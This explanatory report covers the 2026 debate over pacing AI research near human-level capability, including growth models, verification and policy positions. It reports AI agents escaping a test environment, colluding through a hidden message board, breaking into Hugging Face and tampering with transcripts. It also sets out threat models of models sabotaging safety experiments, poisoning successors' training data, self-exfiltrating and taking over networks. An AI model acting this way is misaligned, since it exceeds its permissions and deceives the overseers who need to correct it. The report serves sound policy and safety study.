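# Pacing and verification for AI research near human-level capability

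## What it means for AI to do AI research at human level

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model at or near the highest capability yet reached. A handful of companies build such models, including Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI (formerly xAI), and since about 2025 they have used the models for a growing share of the work of building the next ones. If this continues, AI may at some point do that work as well as the companies' own staff, and later much better. This process, in which AI helps to build better AI, which in turn builds better AI still, is called recursive self-improvement. The prospect has started a dispute about pacing, which means deliberately controlling when companies develop AI above a given level of capability, and about what checks should come before each further step.

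### How companies make a frontier model

A modern AI model is a neural network, a very large set of simple processing units whose connections have adjustable strengths called weights. The model gets its skills through training, which adjusts the weights in response to mistakes so that the outputs improve, rather than from rules written by hand. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the science that drew on more than 100 experts, describes AI development as a series of stages that often overlap in practice.

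Staff first collect and clean the data, much of it from the internet. In pretraining, the model then works through billions or trillions of examples, which for a language model largely means predicting the next piece of text. The run takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. It produces a base model that has learned a great deal but is not yet much use as an assistant. Developers then refine it, largely through reinforcement learning, which rewards good outputs and penalises bad ones. Sometimes people judge the outputs, but in mathematics and programming a computer can often check them instead. Developers alternate this training with evaluation, which tests what the model can do and how it behaves, until they are satisfied with the results and deploy the model.

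The research itself goes on around these stages. Building a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars, so companies test ideas in smaller experiments before committing to a large run. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (2026) divides the labour into engineering (writing code, running the infrastructure, overseeing training) and research (deciding which experiments to run, interpreting the results, choosing what to try next). According to Anthropic, most progress is incremental. Researchers scale something up, see what breaks, fix it and try again.

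All of this uses compute, the computing power needed to train models, run experiments and serve users. Running a trained model is called inference, and a company can run thousands of copies of a model after training it once. Many of those copies work as agents, which means that software around the model lets it plan, use a computer and work for hours without help. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026), a study from Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deceptive behaviour, reports that about 30,000 agents were doing research and engineering at Anthropic at any one time in August 2026.

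Internal deployment is a company's use of a model for its own purposes, including AI research, whether or not the public has access to it. Stix, Pistillo and colleagues (2025) predicted in *AI Behind Closed Doors* that the most advanced systems would be used first inside the companies that develop them. Anthropic's researchers, for example, were already using Mythos Preview in March 2026, before the company announced it in April and declined to release it to the general public. A safety rule that takes effect only at public release would not have applied during that period.

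Alignment is the work of getting AI systems to pursue the goals people intend. It is separate from capability, since a model can be very good at research and still pursue goals its developers never wanted. Pistillo and colleagues quote OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, as writing in September 2026 that "no lab has solved alignment and monitoring to a sufficient degree".

### Which of these steps AI now performs

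Code is the clearest case. Anthropic's model Claude wrote a low single-digit percentage of the code merged into the company's codebase before February 2025, and more than 90% by November 2026. AI also generates and filters training data, supplies the reward signal in reinforcement learning, and does most of the checking of other AI systems' work. Anthropic's automated monitors flag roughly 100,000 records of agent activity a week, and people read about 50 of them.

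People still set the overall direction of research and make the final decisions on large training runs and releases, but they now hand over larger tasks to AI. Claude "leads" 26% of Anthropic's AI research and development, up from under 1% in February 2026, where leading means completing most of a task from a high-level request. Pistillo and colleagues take this as a sign that important decisions, including safety assessments, are passing to AI. That is a lot to infer from the figure, since under the same definition people still supervise the work, correct its course and approve the result.

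Three of Anthropic's tests give a better idea of where the boundary lies. In one, the goal and the measure of success are fixed in advance. Claude receives code that trains a small AI model and must make it run as fast as possible. The best model of May 2025 averaged about a threefold speedup, and Mythos Preview reached about 52-fold in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to reach a fourfold speedup.

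In the next, more open-ended test, Anthropic gave a group of agents a research problem in AI safety, roughly whether a weak model can reliably supervise a stronger one, and let them devise and run every experiment. The agents closed 97% of the gap between the weak supervisor's performance and the strong model's full ability. Two human researchers had closed about 23% in a week. But people had picked the problem and written the scoring rubric, and the result did not carry over cleanly to full-scale models.

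The last test assessed judgement. Anthropic collected 129 moments at which a researcher had taken a wrong turn, showed Claude the work up to that point, and asked what it would do next. A second copy of Claude, which could see how the work had turned out, preferred the model's suggestion to the human's choice 64% of the time. This sample favours the model because the human had chosen badly in every case. On 127 other occasions, where the human's choice had been strong, model suggestions were preferred only about 20% of the time.

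Researchers use the term "research taste" for the ability to judge which problems matter, which results to trust and when to give up on an approach. It is the main advantage that people at the leading labs still have over AI.

### From writing code to superintelligence

AI can write nearly all of a company's code while programmers still specify the work, review it and step in when it goes wrong. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, uses the term "Automated Coder" for AI so useful that a lab would rather lose all its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. The group's *AI Futures Model* (2025) defines this more precisely as AI that, running on 5% of the company's compute, gets as much coding done as the human coders would without any AI.

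A lab could pass that point and still depend on people for research taste, whereas human-level AI research requires AI that can do the work of a leading lab's researchers and engineers about as well as they do. Planned Obsolescence, a blog on AI forecasting, proposes counting AI research as fully automated if firing the leading company's entire technical staff would reduce its rate of progress by less than 25%.

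In the *AI Futures Model*, a "Superhuman AI Researcher" has the research taste of a staff whose members are all as good as the project's best researcher. The name is a little misleading, since the AI's taste need only match the best human's. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (2026) reports that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, set internal targets of an automated research "intern" by September 2026 and "a true automated AI researcher" by March 2028.

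These milestones all concern AI research alone, whereas superintelligence is AI that far exceeds the best humans at virtually all cognitive tasks. The *AI Futures Model* defines "far" as at least twice the gap between the median professional and the best human. If the median professional is at 0 and the best human is at 3, superintelligence begins at 9. AI that only matches the top experts in virtually every field falls below that threshold.

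These distinctions matter in practice. Planned Obsolescence points out that for someone who expects powerful AI within a few years, changing the definition can easily double or triple the time they forecast. Two people who both want a halt "at human level" may have quite different moments in mind.

### Two meanings of verification

"Verification" covers two activities in this debate. System checks are tests and audits of whether an AI system, or the process that trains it, is safe. Compliance verification means checking whether a company or country is keeping to a limit it has accepted. Success at one does not guarantee success at the other. A lab could keep to an agreed cap on compute and still train a model that deceives its users, or secretly break the cap and train one that behaves well.

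Testing a model and checking on a rival also present different obstacles. Testers now have to deal with models that recognise a test and change their behaviour during it. Checking on a rival means finding out what is running in its data centres, and Anthropic considers training runs far easier to hide than missile silos. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), proposes that every frontier company admit embedded evaluators, outside assessors with continuing, employee-like access. They would do both jobs, examining models and training methods and confirming that the company was keeping its promises.

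### The pacing debate, 2023 to 2026

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit, published an open letter calling on all AI labs to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. The letter said the pause should be public and verifiable, and that governments should impose a moratorium if the labs did not act quickly. No leading lab paused. Amodei still thinks the idea made little sense at the time, because people could learn little about the dangers from such weak models. He compares it to studying human psychology through experiments on bacteria.

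On 4 June 2026 Anthropic published *When AI builds itself*, which warned that AI able to design its own successors could arrive before most institutions were ready for it. Anthropic wanted the world to have the option of slowing or temporarily pausing frontier development, and expected to slow or pause its own work if other leading developers verifiably did the same. It did not offer to stop alone, which it thought would mostly change which developer was in the lead.

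Critics doubted the sincerity of Anthropic's warning. Stokel-Walker (2026) notes in *Anthropic warns AI may soon begin recursive self-improvement* that the warning came days after the company had confidentially filed to sell shares to the public. The mathematician Noah Giansiracusa told Stokel-Walker that a slowdown was "literally impossible", and that Elon Musk, for one, would never agree to it.

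On 28 July employees of the rival companies warned in a joint statement, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), of a real risk that AI development would speed up beyond anyone's ability to understand or control the resulting systems. They asked the US government to support international work on the technical methods and institutions needed to "deliberately pace the frontier" of automated AI research. More than 1,200 people signed within about a day, and 1,386 had signed by the autumn. The signatories included Amodei, the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta, and Shane Legg, a co-founder of Google DeepMind.

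The AI workers wanted to be able to slow down later, with a neutral party holding every company to the same rules, but they did not ask any company to slow down then. *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had talked to many of them, said they did not want a pause. Some had reservations even about being able to slow down later. Ilya Sutskever, who runs Safe Superintelligence, commented that the effort would work only if it was international, and that a bad version could make things worse.

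By September the mood had changed, in part because OpenAI had disclosed in July that its models had escaped a test environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier* at 10 a.m. Eastern time on Saturday 12 September. Musk, who heads SpaceXAI, wrote an hour later that "Dario is right". Altman agreed at 12:30, and at 7 p.m. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind called the direction correct but said the details still needed work (Berkowitz, 2026, *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*).

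The heads of four competing labs had endorsed slower development within nine hours, but it is less clear what they had agreed to. Amodei committed Anthropic to embedded evaluators immediately, asked governments to require the same of other companies, and proposed coordination first among democracies and then worldwide. He also wrote that pacing did not mean halting training or technical progress. The replies Berkowitz quotes contain no speed, date or limit. Connor Martin (2026), in *Why AI’s Biggest Rivals Are Suddenly Calling for Restraint*, attributes the preference for "pace" over "pause" to a shared fatalism among people in the industry, who assume that somebody will build the technology eventually and hope to slow it enough for the safeguards to catch up. On 29 September the White House issued an accord on superintelligence.

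There are now four competing views on who should set the pace of AI research and on what evidence. Some people want companies to continue development and fix faults as they appear. Others would give a new model more users or more freedom only after it passes set tests. A third group wants the law to set how fast AI research may go, so that no company has to hold back alone. The most restrictive view is that countries should stop development together, before or when AI reaches the level of human experts.

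## Why the period just before superintelligence may be especially dangerous

Each of these views depends partly on how dangerous the period between human-level AI research and superintelligence would be. Many researchers expect it to be more dangerous than the years before it, because AI might then improve faster than people could check it, and because a misaligned model might be helping to build the next one. These reasons are separate, so someone who doubts that research will accelerate much can still object to a misaligned model training its successor.

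### How AI research could speed itself up

In 1965 the mathematician I. J. Good argued that a machine better than people at every intellectual activity would also be better at designing machines, so an "intelligence explosion" would "unquestionably" follow. But Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) point out in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* that an explosion need not follow if new ideas become harder to find or some necessary input runs short.

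The standard growth model starts from a quantity A, the level of a lab's software. A doubling of A might mean, for example, that the lab can get the same performance from half the computation. The speed at which A improves depends on the amount of research labour, E, and on how far the software has already come:

dA/dt = E^λ · A^(1−β)

The exponent λ (lambda) describes how progress scales with the number of researchers. At λ = 1, doubling the number of researchers doubles progress. Below 1, progress less than doubles because researchers partly duplicate each other's work, which economists call "stepping on toes". The exponent β (beta) describes how much harder new ideas become to find as researchers use up the easy ones, an effect called "fishing out".

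While people do the research, E grows only as fast as the lab can hire. Once AI supplies all the labour, better software lets the same chips run more or better AI researchers, so E rises in proportion to A. Substituting this into the equation and dividing by A gives the growth rate of the software:

(1/A) · dA/dt = k · A^(λ−β)

Here k is a constant. If λ−β is positive, each improvement makes the next one come sooner, but if it is negative, progress slows down even though AI is doing all the work.

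Suppose the first doubling of A takes 180 days. If λ−β = 0.5, each doubling multiplies the growth rate by about 1.41, so the second doubling takes about 71% as long as the first, or 127 days. If λ−β = −0.5, the second doubling takes about 41% longer than the first, or 255 days.

| Doubling of A | Days if λ−β = 0.5 | Days if λ−β = −0.5 | Share of the shrinking interval that a 60-day test fills |
|---|---|---|---|
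| First | 180 | 180 | 33% |
| Second | 127 | 255 | 47% |
| Third | 90 | 360 | 67% |
| Fourth | 64 | 509 | 94% |
| Fifth | 45 | 720 | 133% |

Both labs have fully automated their research and start at the same speed. One improves its software 32-fold in about 506 days, while the other takes five and a half years.

In *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) try to estimate which case is closer to the truth. Their co-authors include OpenAI's chief scientist, a co-founder of Anthropic, and Geoffrey Hinton. They average Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill's estimates for three subfields of AI research and get λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01. The difference is 0.39, so each doubling takes about 76% as long as the last. If the first takes 4.5 months, progress is ten times faster after about 17 months, and what would take a year at today's pace takes about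 five weeks.

These estimates are weak evidence. In two of the three subfields, the 90% range for the ratio of λ to β extends well below 1, where progress slows down. Ho and Whitfill measured research labour by counting the people who had published in a field. Their data also come from years when compute was growing fast, so some of the gains they attribute to software may have come from more chips. But most such estimates leave out improvements made after pretraining, and including them would raise the ratio.

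The λ estimate of 1.40 is odd because it implies that doubling the number of researchers raises output about 2.6-fold. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, takes λ to be at most 1. If λ were 1 and β stayed at 1.01, there would be no acceleration. This does not refute the estimate, because both figures come from the same data and β would probably fall too. It does show how easily the result could change from acceleration to deceleration.

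Even without lasting acceleration, the switch to AI labour could bring a large one-off jump. OpenAI has enough inference chips to generate about 10 trillion tokens (short pieces of text) a day. Models in one set of research tasks produced about 500,000 tokens in runs of up to eight hours. Chan and colleagues divide the first figure by the second to get the equivalent of about 20 million researchers, with a plausible range from 2 million to 200 million, compared with the thousands that leading companies now employ. The estimate depends on expert-level AI costing no more to run than today's models and on the company using all of this capacity for research.

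### What could hold acceleration back

The equation's most serious weakness is that it has no term for compute. A new idea in AI is of little use until somebody has tested it, which takes chips. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that experiments took about 90% of OpenAI's research compute in 2024, and final training runs only 10%. A lab with a million AI researchers can still run only a thousand experiments if that is all its chips allow.

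How much this matters depends on whether labour can substitute for compute, for instance because cleverer researchers choose better experiments, or whether the two are complements, so that a shortage of one limits what more of the other can achieve. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, show that a software-only explosion requires fairly easy substitution. They tried to estimate how easy substitution is from changes in the relative prices of labour and compute, but the results were inconclusive. If useful experiments must grow in step with the largest training runs, the limited data suggest that software alone cannot produce an explosion.

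More efficient algorithms do not solve the problem by themselves, because they reduce the compute needed for experiments and full training runs in the same proportion. A better reply is that small experiments can predict results at large scale. Researchers already extrapolate from very small models, and AI researchers might learn to do it better. But some ideas help much only at large scale. The gains from the transformer, the network design behind today's language models, are small at first and become large as training compute increases.

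Cunningham and colleagues give an extreme version of this in which capability equals T multiplied by the smaller of A and T, where A is the quality of the algorithms and T is training compute. Once A passes T, better algorithms stop helping, and capability stays at T² until more chips arrive. They also suggest that labs may have found algorithms suited to large scale because they were scaling up. A lab with a fixed stock of chips might then look for different algorithms.

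The model already accounts for diminishing returns through β. People who doubt an explosion often point to agriculture, computer chips and drug development, where each further step has taken more researchers than the last. The usual reply is that better AI produces more AI researchers, while better crops do not produce more crop scientists. This reply works only while there are still improvements to find. In *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, a paper from the research group Forethought, Davidson and Houlden therefore also model how far software is from its limits. If the limit is close, even a positive λ−β gives only a short burst of rapid progress.

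Some parts of the work may also be hard to automate. Suppose two processes each account for half the cost of training a model, and AI can improve only one of them. If AI makes that one 100 times cheaper, the total cost falls from 100 to 50.5, so training becomes less than twice as efficient. Cunningham and colleagues call such an episode a "growth spurt". Chan and colleagues cite theoretical work in which fast enough automation overcomes such obstacles, but there are no good data on which tasks will take longest to automate.

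Acceleration might also be confined to certain skills. AI can learn programming, mathematics and algorithm design from answers that a computer checks immediately, while in biology it often has to wait for laboratory results. AI research mostly involves skills that can be checked quickly. A lab's AI could therefore improve rapidly at coding and hacking while its other skills lagged, which could put computer networks at risk.

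Ord raises a different difficulty. In the worked example, the doublings keep getting shorter, and an infinite number of them would finish within about 615 days, which is impossible. Ord proves that growth of this kind requires the "generation time", the time needed to complete one loop of improvement, to shrink rapidly towards zero. Frontier training runs can take three months or more, and although AI may shorten them, some minimum seems likely. Ord expects growth to speed up for a while, settle at a fast but steady rate and finally level off. This pattern rules out infinite growth, but the practical problem remains, because software that doubled every 45 days would still be improving four times as fast as at the start of the example.

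In a note published by METR (2026), an organisation that tests AI models, Cunningham and one co-author write that they do not find the evidence for any one bottleneck overwhelming and cannot rule out a long and rapid acceleration. The theory does not support a stronger conclusion in either direction. By the rough calculation in Cunningham et al., the feedback is still too weak to sustain itself, because a one-point gain on a standard capability index raises research productivity by about 9%, below the 15% threshold.

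### Why checks may not keep up

Suppose a proper test of a new model takes 60 days. In the accelerating case, that is a third of the first interval but longer than the entire fifth. If the lab keeps working during the test, by the fifth doubling its software will have more than doubled before the results arrive, and the results will apply to a system the lab has already replaced.

If the lab stops and waits each time, the five intervals become 240, 187, 150, 124 and 105 days, and the fifth doubling finishes on day 806 instead of day 506. Waiting adds a third to the first interval but more than doubles the fifth, so the temptation to skip the test grows as the system becomes more powerful. A compulsory wait also sets a minimum for Ord's generation time, because no doubling can take less than 60 days, however good the AI researchers become.

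The 60 days are an assumption, and AI could help shorten them by writing tests and reading the results. Chan and colleagues accept that AI could speed up safety research too. But some of the work is hard to speed up. Staff have to understand the test results and decide what to do, and any serious fault has to be repaired and the repair tested. In *Bare Minimum Mitigations for Autonomous AI Development*, Clymer, Duan and colleagues (2025) use the term "adaptation lag" for safety measures trailing behind fast-changing capabilities, and say it is arguably already a problem.

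Not every doubling of A requires a full test. Ord notes that the standard model describes a growing supply of AI labour, so a doubling may only mean that the lab can run twice as many copies of the same model. The argument for checking is stronger when models gain new abilities. But more copies can also create new risks. About 1,200 OpenAI agents took part in the incident that led to the Hugging Face break-in in July 2026. OpenAI had set them to work in isolation, but they coordinated through a makeshift message board.

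Society outside the labs adjusts even more slowly. AI could speed up the design of both viruses and vaccines, as Chan and colleagues observe, but a virus spreads by itself, while someone has to manufacture a vaccine and give it to each person. Ord adds that if each release is a much bigger jump than the last, society cannot learn from the harm done by models of intermediate power.

### How a model could influence its successor

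A model with goals its developers did not intend could pass them on in the course of ordinary research. Clymer and colleagues, who drew on a two-day workshop with 20 participants, describe how this might happen. The model might embed its goals in training data it writes for the next model. It might falsify the results of an important safety experiment, or delay one by putting bugs in the code. Developers also use AI to judge how other models behave, and if the judge failed to report harmful behaviour, that behaviour would go uncorrected in the next model.

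Most faults in a model disappear when the company withdraws it. A fault that the model has passed to its successor might not, because the successor would train the next model. Ord warns that a single unaligned AI could deliberately corrupt all subsequent AIs. To be sure of removing the fault, a company might have to return to the last version it trusted and discard everything since, and it would lose much more by doing so when progress is fast.

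For a model to shape its successor, several uncertain things have to go wrong together. The model must have a lasting goal, pursue it across many separate copies, escape monitoring and know enough about training to make the goal stick in a different network. Clymer and colleagues describe possible mechanisms rather than recorded cases. The July incident is partial evidence, since the agents tried to conceal their activity by tampering with the transcripts, but this falls short of shaping a successor.

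People may also become worse at catching such behaviour. Chan and colleagues argue that as people do less of the research themselves, they could lose the opportunities and expertise they need to find and fix problems.

The danger before superintelligence requires only a model that does much of the research and is skilled enough to deceive its overseers, so it could arise even if AI does not accelerate research. Both conditions become more likely as AI approaches the level of human researchers. Even if every proposed bottleneck to acceleration turned out to be real, a lab could spend years with such a model.

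### Secrecy, theft and rivalry

Companies appear to use their best models internally for weeks to months before releasing them, according to Fist and Khan of the Institute for Progress, a policy research group. The faster progress is, the further behind this delay leaves the public and any government that looks only at released models. In the accelerating example, a 90-day delay lasts half as long as the first doubling. By the start of the fifth doubling, the same delay would leave them more than two doublings behind, because the fifth and sixth doublings together take only 77 days.

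Fist and Khan think this could give one company a large advantage in hacking, persuasion or economic power, though they call the concern speculative. *AI Behind Closed Doors* describes a "winner takes all" dynamic in which the leading company automates the work of its researchers, its scarcest labour, and so extends its lead. It warns that power could build up this way before anyone outside the company detected it.

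Theft becomes more serious for a similar reason. A thief who steals an ordinary model's weights gets a product that will soon be out of date, but one who steals a model that can do AI research could use it to build stronger systems without first recruiting talented staff. Clymer and colleagues also worry that a model might copy itself out of the company, acquire resources and keep improving, becoming extremely dangerous only months or years later. The compute objection applies even more strongly here. If progress requires huge numbers of chips, a thief or an escaped model without them will make little progress.

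Competition makes this harder to manage. If one lab runs the 60-day test and its rival does not, the careful lab falls a third of a doubling behind in the first interval and more than a whole doubling behind in the fifth. States face the same pressure. Chan and colleagues suggest that a country could turn a modest military lead into a decisive one, and that this prospect might prompt its rivals to take or threaten preemptive action.

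Better security does not remove all of these dangers at once. A company that guards its models perfectly prevents their theft, but it also keeps the advantage they provide to itself. Clymer and colleagues acknowledge that the spread of AI can strengthen defences against misuse and keep power from concentrating.

### Why time may be worth more at this stage

The same abilities that make these models dangerous also make them useful for safety research. Amodei thinks there was little to learn from the models of 2023 but describes the current ones as an "almost endless gold mine of insight" into how to build AI well and how it can go wrong. Amodei also believes, as a judgement rather than a calculation, that an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk of a serious failure if companies spent it on alignment.

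The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* (2026) goes further and argues that a month gained late in the process is worth more than a month gained early, because the risk of going too fast is higher by then and smarter AI can help with alignment and governance. The group also sees a reason to go slowly while models are still weak. If a company cannot prevent theft or distillation, in which a competitor trains its own model on the outputs of a better one, there is less for others to take at that stage.

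Relying on AI for this help is risky because the models most useful for safety research are also the ones best able to sabotage it. The argument depends on there being a period when models are good enough to contribute and people can still check their work. Nobody knows how long that period would last. If research accelerates as in the first column of the table, it could last only months, which is the main reason for wanting to lengthen it.

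### Is the danger really concentrated here?

Some evidence points to a longer and more diffuse risk. Chan and colleagues note that AI could become superhuman in fields such as hacking and mathematics long before it does so in general, which would give society more time to respond. Even AI that was superhuman at everything might not transform technology quickly, because experiments take time, new materials need supply chains and regulators must give approval. On this view, most of the harm would come over many years, after companies and governments had adopted AI throughout the economy. A slowdown that covered only a short period at a few labs would then miss much of that harm.

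The strongest reason to think this period is especially dangerous is that a mistake and its consequences can be years apart. If a company trains a model with hidden goals, the harm may come only after release, but the time to prevent it was during training. The same is true of a model that escapes and becomes dangerous later. So this may be the period in which errors become hardest to undo, even if they cause little visible damage at the time. This reasoning applies to misalignment and theft, but not to unemployment or to customers misusing a model that behaves as its developers intended. Slower research would only give people more time to prepare for those problems.

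The dangerous period may also have already begun. Amodei worries that within 6 to 12 months of September 2026, a swarm of agents as misaligned as those in the July incident, but more capable, could take over the entire internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers. The damage might run to hundreds of billions of dollars. Such an attack would not require superintelligence or an intelligence explosion, and it could happen even with λ−β well below zero. Slower progress would, however, allow more time to respond. In the decelerating case, the fifth doubling takes almost two years, and a 60-day test takes up a twelfth of that time.

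## The view that development should continue and faults be fixed as they appear

The least restrictive of the four views leaves the pace of AI research to the companies doing it. Its most powerful supporter is President Donald Trump, who rejected the September calls for a slowdown. David Sacks, a Trump adviser and former White House "AI czar", told CBS News in an interview that the alarm about AI "is becoming a panic" (*It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe*).

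People can hold this view and still believe that AI can cause harm. They only need to believe that companies will find and fix most faults as they go, and that slowing down would do more harm than the faults do.

### What a delay would cost

In *The Pacing of the Frontier*, the blogger thezvi lists three basic objections to a pause. One is that AI's potential is too great to put off. If AI speeds up drug discovery, some people will die during a delay whom those drugs would have saved. And if AI would raise annual economic growth from 2% to 4%, a one-year delay would leave output about 2% lower in every later year.

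A rough calculation shows how much a delay would have to reduce the risk that AI kills everyone in order to save lives overall. About 60 million people die each year. On the extreme assumption that superintelligence would prevent all of these deaths, a year's delay would lose 60 million lives, or 0.75% of the world's 8 billion people. The delay would therefore have to lower the risk by more than 0.75 percentage points. If superintelligence would prevent only a million deaths a year, a reduction of about 0.01 points would be enough.

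So whether a delay is justified depends mostly on how large the risk is and whether the delay would reduce it. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, puts the chance of AI killing all humans within the next decade above 10%, according to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race*. On that estimate, a year's delay would be justified even in the extreme case if it removed about a thirteenth of the risk. Someone who puts the risk near zero would expect the same delay to cause deaths and prevent almost none.

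Supporters of pacing also dispute how much it would delay. Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, who signed the employees' statement in July, wants a temporary slowdown to a rate of progress "still much faster than even today's rate". *Inside Anthropic and OpenAI's Move to Slow AI* (Cheng, 2026) quotes Amodei as similarly expecting that "progress will still seem fast". Doctors and scientists could keep using existing models. The objection about delay is therefore much stronger against a full halt than against pacing, although holding back a tenfold acceleration would still postpone any benefits it might have brought.

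### Whether rivals would use the time

The administration's main argument is about China. In September 2026 Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent ruled out a pause, saying China would not join it. He told reporters that if China pulled ahead on AI, "nothing else matters", according to Axios. In May Trump had called off signing an executive order on AI because it might "get in the way of that lead", Fortune (2026) reported. He later signed a version that set up a voluntary framework for companies to share certain advanced models with the government. Sacks went further in Fox Business' *Ex-White House ‘AI czar’ warns US could lose AI race to China*, warning that the US could lose the race if it created "an FDA for AI", an agency that would approve models as the Food and Drug Administration approves medicines. He said "every month counts" because the lead is only months.

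This is a good argument against the United States stopping alone, but few of the proposals involve that. Anthropic offered to slow down only if other leading developers did the same, and Amodei would restrict chip exports to countries that stayed outside an agreement. Bessent may be right that China would refuse, but the administration has shown little interest in finding out. The Star's *Trump rejects calls to work with China on AI safety* (2026) reports that Trump turned down such cooperation despite progress at a summit with Xi Jinping. A lead is also less valuable if the leading country cannot control its AI systems.

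Sacks argues that companies that think they are going too fast can slow down without Washington's permission. *David Sacks Just Called Big AI's Bluff* (Bolt, 2026) reports this argument with approval. The companies reply that none of them can risk slowing down alone. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) compares their position to the prisoner's dilemma, in which each player does better by continuing, whatever the others do, although all would be better off if all held back.

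OpenAI's actions partly support Sacks. The company paused parts of its frontier development after the Hugging Face break-in without waiting for its rivals, though it still released GPT-6 Astra in early September. The AI safety researcher Geoffrey Irving also rejects the comparison with the prisoner's dilemma. He thinks the situation is now so dangerous that a lab should stop even if it has to stop alone, and that if one lab stopped, the next would find it easier to do the same.

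But Sacks's two positions are hard to reconcile. If every month matters in the competition with China, a voluntary slowdown by companies hurts the country as much as one required by law.

### Learning from faults in use

An engineering argument for continuing is that use reveals faults that tests miss. Suppose a fault appears in one conversation in a million. Ten thousand test conversations have about a 1% chance of producing it at least once, whereas a service that handles ten million conversations a day will produce it about ten times daily. Customers also do things that no tester thought of. If a company withholds a model, the fault remains and the company loses its best chance of finding it.

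The Hugging Face case supports part of this view, because OpenAI's own checks missed a serious fault. The agents' message board had been available to OpenAI's models for months of training, and the company noticed it only after the break-in. But the break-in happened during a cybersecurity test, with no customers involved. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that Anthropic's four disclosed cases of Claude models entering other organisations' systems also began in test environments. These incidents show that companies learn from accidents, but they provide little evidence about what wider release would have taught.

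Developers sometimes have the information they need and fail to act on it. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, cites a *New York Times* report that OpenAI executives had brushed aside internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. More use of the models would not have helped, because managers were already ignoring the warnings they had.

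Fixing faults as they appear works when somebody can notice the fault, trace its cause and withdraw the model before the damage spreads. Most product faults meet these conditions. For example, a company whose chatbot gives bad tax advice can correct the fault within days and compensate the customer.

Other errors cannot be undone. Nobody can recall weights that are public or stolen, or a model that has escaped, and a hidden goal that one model passes to another may remain after the first model is gone. *Big AI wants to slow down AI research*, an EconoTimes article reprinted from The Conversation, gives the Boeing 737 Max as an example of self-regulation failing under competitive pressure. Boeing hid the aircraft's limitations while trying to catch up with Airbus, and people died. But aviation authorities could still ground every 737 Max while Boeing fixed it.

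Supporters can fairly answer that no AI has yet caused a disaster of this kind. That record is reassuring about faults like those already seen, but it comes from models less capable than the ones in dispute. A company could also release a model to a few closely watched users first, which would keep much of the benefit of learning from use and limit the harm.

### Customers' trust and the courts

Without a regulator, something else has to restrain AI companies. Jensen Huang, whose company Nvidia sells most of the chips used to train frontier models, thinks customers will. At the White House on 29 September he said, "Trust and innovation are not in conflict. Safety is how trust is earned." Mark Zuckerberg of Meta spoke there of the need to build public confidence that the technology works as intended, according to Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises*.

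A bank will not keep paying for an agent that breaks into its systems, so AI companies have a commercial reason to prevent such faults. That reason is weaker when the victim is not a customer. The model that attacked Hugging Face, for example, did not harm it as a customer, and buyers may keep choosing the most capable product even if it endangers other people.

In the Council on Foreign Relations' *Trump's AI Safety Pact Is Toothless. But There Is a Path Forward*, Connor Martin argues that a company has a business reason to move money, staff and compute into safety only if the next dollar spent there earns as much as the next dollar spent on capability. Anthropic had an operating loss of $8 billion on revenue of $4.6 billion in 2025, which leaves it little room for unprofitable spending.

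Sacks also wants the courts to discipline AI companies through product liability, rather than a system of approvals (Constantin, 2026, *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down*). Europe's strict liability rules start on 9 December 2026. Liability lets people sue even if they had no dealings with the company that harmed them, and it lets a company decide for itself how to avoid harm. But a company cannot pay out more than it owns, so the threat of a lawsuit is weakest for the largest disasters, the very worst of which would leave nobody able to sue.

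### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026 Trump and the leaders of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which makes much of this view a written promise. The accord, formally titled "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities", has one page of text and one page of signatures. The company signatories were Sundar Pichai of Google, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Zuckerberg of Meta, Elon Musk of xAI, Huang of Nvidia and Greg Brockman, the president of OpenAI.

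The accord's name is a little confusing because it covers today's frontier models as well as future systems that would far exceed human experts. According to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026), Trump signed an order the same day replacing the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence" in official use.

Webindia123's *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (2026) quotes much of the accord's text. The accord begins with the principle that every company is responsible for developing its own technology safely, then sets out "four layers of controls and audits".

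| Layer | Who does the work | What the accord asks of them |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The teams operating the company's controls | Monitor the capabilities and alignment of models in training and deployment, including cyber, biological and chemical threats, and make sure models do not hack or enter systems in unintended ways |
| 2 | An internal team | Check that the controls, monitoring and detection work as intended and that the company repairs any faults |
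| 3 | An independent external auditor or evaluator | Assess separately whether the controls, monitoring and detection work |
| 4 | An independent committee of the board of directors | Receive reports from the teams and auditors, and make sure the company repairs the faults they find |

The first layer applies during training, so the accord covers unreleased models. But it sets no deadline for putting any layer in place and no level of capability at which a company must stop. Each company also finds its own auditor, which reports its findings to the company's board.

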